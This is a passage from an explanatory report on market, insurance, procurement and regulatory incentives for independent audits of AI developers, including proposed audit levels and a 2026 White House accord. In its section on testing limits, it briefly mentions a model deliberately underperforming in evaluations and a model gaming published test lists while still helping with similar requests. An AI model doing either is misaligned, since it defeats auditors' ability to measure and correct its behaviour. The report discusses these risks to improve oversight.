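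What people say they would pay may also differ from what they actually pay. In Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 1,999 American users of AI assistants chose between hypothetical plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and $2.97 to keep the conversations out of AI training. Yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant used their conversations for training.

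Higher trust didn't give Claude a larger market share either. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. People who knew of Claude but didn't use it trusted it much less than its users did, which suggests that experience with a product strongly affects trust in it. A certificate might help a new vendor get its first trial, but this survey didn't test that. Zou works for the company Profound, and the experiment measured stated preferences.

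All of these payments would protect the person paying. The experiments didn't test whether people would pay extra for a model that was less likely to help a criminal attack someone else, so they provide very little evidence about demand for that kind of safety.

### Buyers, insurers and laws that can require an audit

AI safety may sell even if individual customers don't care about harm to strangers, as long as a large customer refuses to buy without an audit. That customer's purchasing department doesn't have to understand the audit report, because one expert can decide which reports are acceptable and everyone else can check whether a vendor has one. The British government uses Cyber Essentials this way for some contracts.

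Suppose an AI developer earns $40 million a year in profit from government contracts, and the government begins requiring an audit that costs $5 million. The developer will pay for the audit to keep the contracts. If the audit covers how the whole company prevents misuse, people who never bought anything from the developer also benefit. Brundage and colleagues recommend such requirements in government purchasing, especially for health and defense.

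This works only on developers that need the government's business. A developer that earns $1 million from the same government would lose money by paying for the audit, and might leave that market. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling products. A government also loses much of its influence once its agencies depend on a product, as they did with Microsoft's GCC High.

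Insurers could impose a similar requirement. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special coverage for it. An insurer could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. AIUC, which employs some of the paper's many authors, has proposed an underwriting standard that does this. The claims vendor would then have a financial reason to choose an audited model, and the model's developer a reason to get audited.

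But insurers care mainly about the losses they have promised to cover. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $20 million accident as in a $20 billion disaster, so it has no financial reason to ask for safeguards that would only keep the first from becoming the second. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is most likely to help with ordinary risks from using AI, and less likely with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most capable models. They want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, so that businesses know what their policies cover.

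### Standards in the EU AI Act

A law can require safety even when no customer asks for it. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but many of these requirements are general. For example, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the details. Once the European Commission has officially listed a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

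An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide this presumption. The Act also lets companies assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, so a system can comply without an outside certifier examining it.

The Commission proposed delaying the duties partly because the standards have taken longer than planned. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the duties for high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date is 16 months after the original deadline of August 2, 2026. A-LIGN cites the 2026 deadline as a reason for companies to get certified, so the delay makes its argument less urgent.

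The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply with them. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the code fully covers intentional misuse, unintended behavior and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The rules therefore apply to many of the dangers that customers have little reason to pay to reduce.

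### Four levels of audit for AI developers

Anyone who requires an audit has to say how thorough it must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus limited internal information | Yes, after early pilots |
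| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with further investment |
| 3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect deliberate deception by the company | Not yet |

In a level 1 audit, the auditor might switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and test what the model can do without them, but would still rely on the company for much of the information. In a level 2 audit, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and interview employees to see whether managers follow the safety policy when a release is late. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a general minimum for the most capable models, and level 2 soon for the companies closest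 to the state of the art. They count the research group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits.

Their auditor looks at the whole company because a developer can have many models. Its public model might refuse to help with a cyberattack while employees use a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions. An auditor who tested only the public model could report accurate results and still give a misleading picture of the company. A company-wide audit is therefore better suited than a product certificate to dangers that arise before a company sells anything.

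The levels would also help buyers, because "independently audited" could describe two weeks of testing or six months of access to internal records, and a purchasing department could tell the difference from a single number. But a level measures how thoroughly the auditor looked rather than how safe the company is. In principle, a level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

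Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test AI and would gain from more auditing, but they are candid about the obstacles. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, and that evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for deeper access and sometimes for money.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a set of commitments to the White House, including one to hire outside auditors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the agreement named no auditors and isn't legally binding.

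The companies later agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

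One advantage of the accord over customer demand is that six competitors committed to audits together, so none of them gains by going without. If only the most careful company paid for an audit, it would bear a cost that its rivals avoided.

The commitments are much weaker on what the auditor must do. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and no deadline requires the auditor to finish. The internal standards aren't due until a month after the auditor is hired, so the auditor may start before there are standards to audit against. A company could meet the published dates with an audit at level 2 or one that falls short of level 1.

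Two audit firms have criticized the accord, and both sell the kind of work it calls for. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both firms would prefer rules that keep cheaper rivals out, but the problem they describe is real, as the $6,000 SOC 2 report showed.

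### Fast-changing models, missing tests and cheap audits

Even a careful audit can quickly go out of date, as the claims agent's test results would after a change of model. Smaller changes can have the same effect, such as letting an existing model use a new tool or loosening a filter, and a developer can make either one in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

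Under one proposal, each audit finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors could review things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would prompt another review, and software would monitor smaller changes. This would be more useful than a yearly certificate, but it would cost more and require the developer to give auditors continuous access.

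The lack of agreed tests is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most capable systems. The insurer can set its own limit on wrong payments by the claims agent and test the agent on old claims, but nobody can test for a disaster that way. To be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million attempts without a failure, and those attempts would have to resemble what real attackers will try. The result would be even less reliable if the model deliberately performed worse in tests than in use, a behavior Brundage and colleagues say auditors should check for.

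Developers may also train for whatever test becomes the standard. A model could learn to refuse the exact requests on a published list while still helping with similar ones. Keeping the test questions secret reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test.

Finally, a cheap audit can displace a demanding one, as with SOC 2. Suppose one firm would charge $3 million to spend months inside a developer's systems, and another would charge $200,000 to review the developer's documents. If customers and the White House accept either one as an "external audit", a developer that chooses the first spends an extra $2.8 million and gains no advantage with customers.

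Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also want an oversight body for AI auditors, modeled on the board that inspects auditors of listed US companies. This body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work, which would partly answer Desai's question. Creating it with real enforcement powers would probably require new laws and take time.

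A large customer can act sooner by writing specific audit requirements into its contracts. A health agency could require a level 2 audit from a firm it has approved, and reject the report for any model released after the auditor finished. The $200,000 document review would no longer be enough, and the developer would have to decide whether the agency's business was worth the extra $2.8 million.
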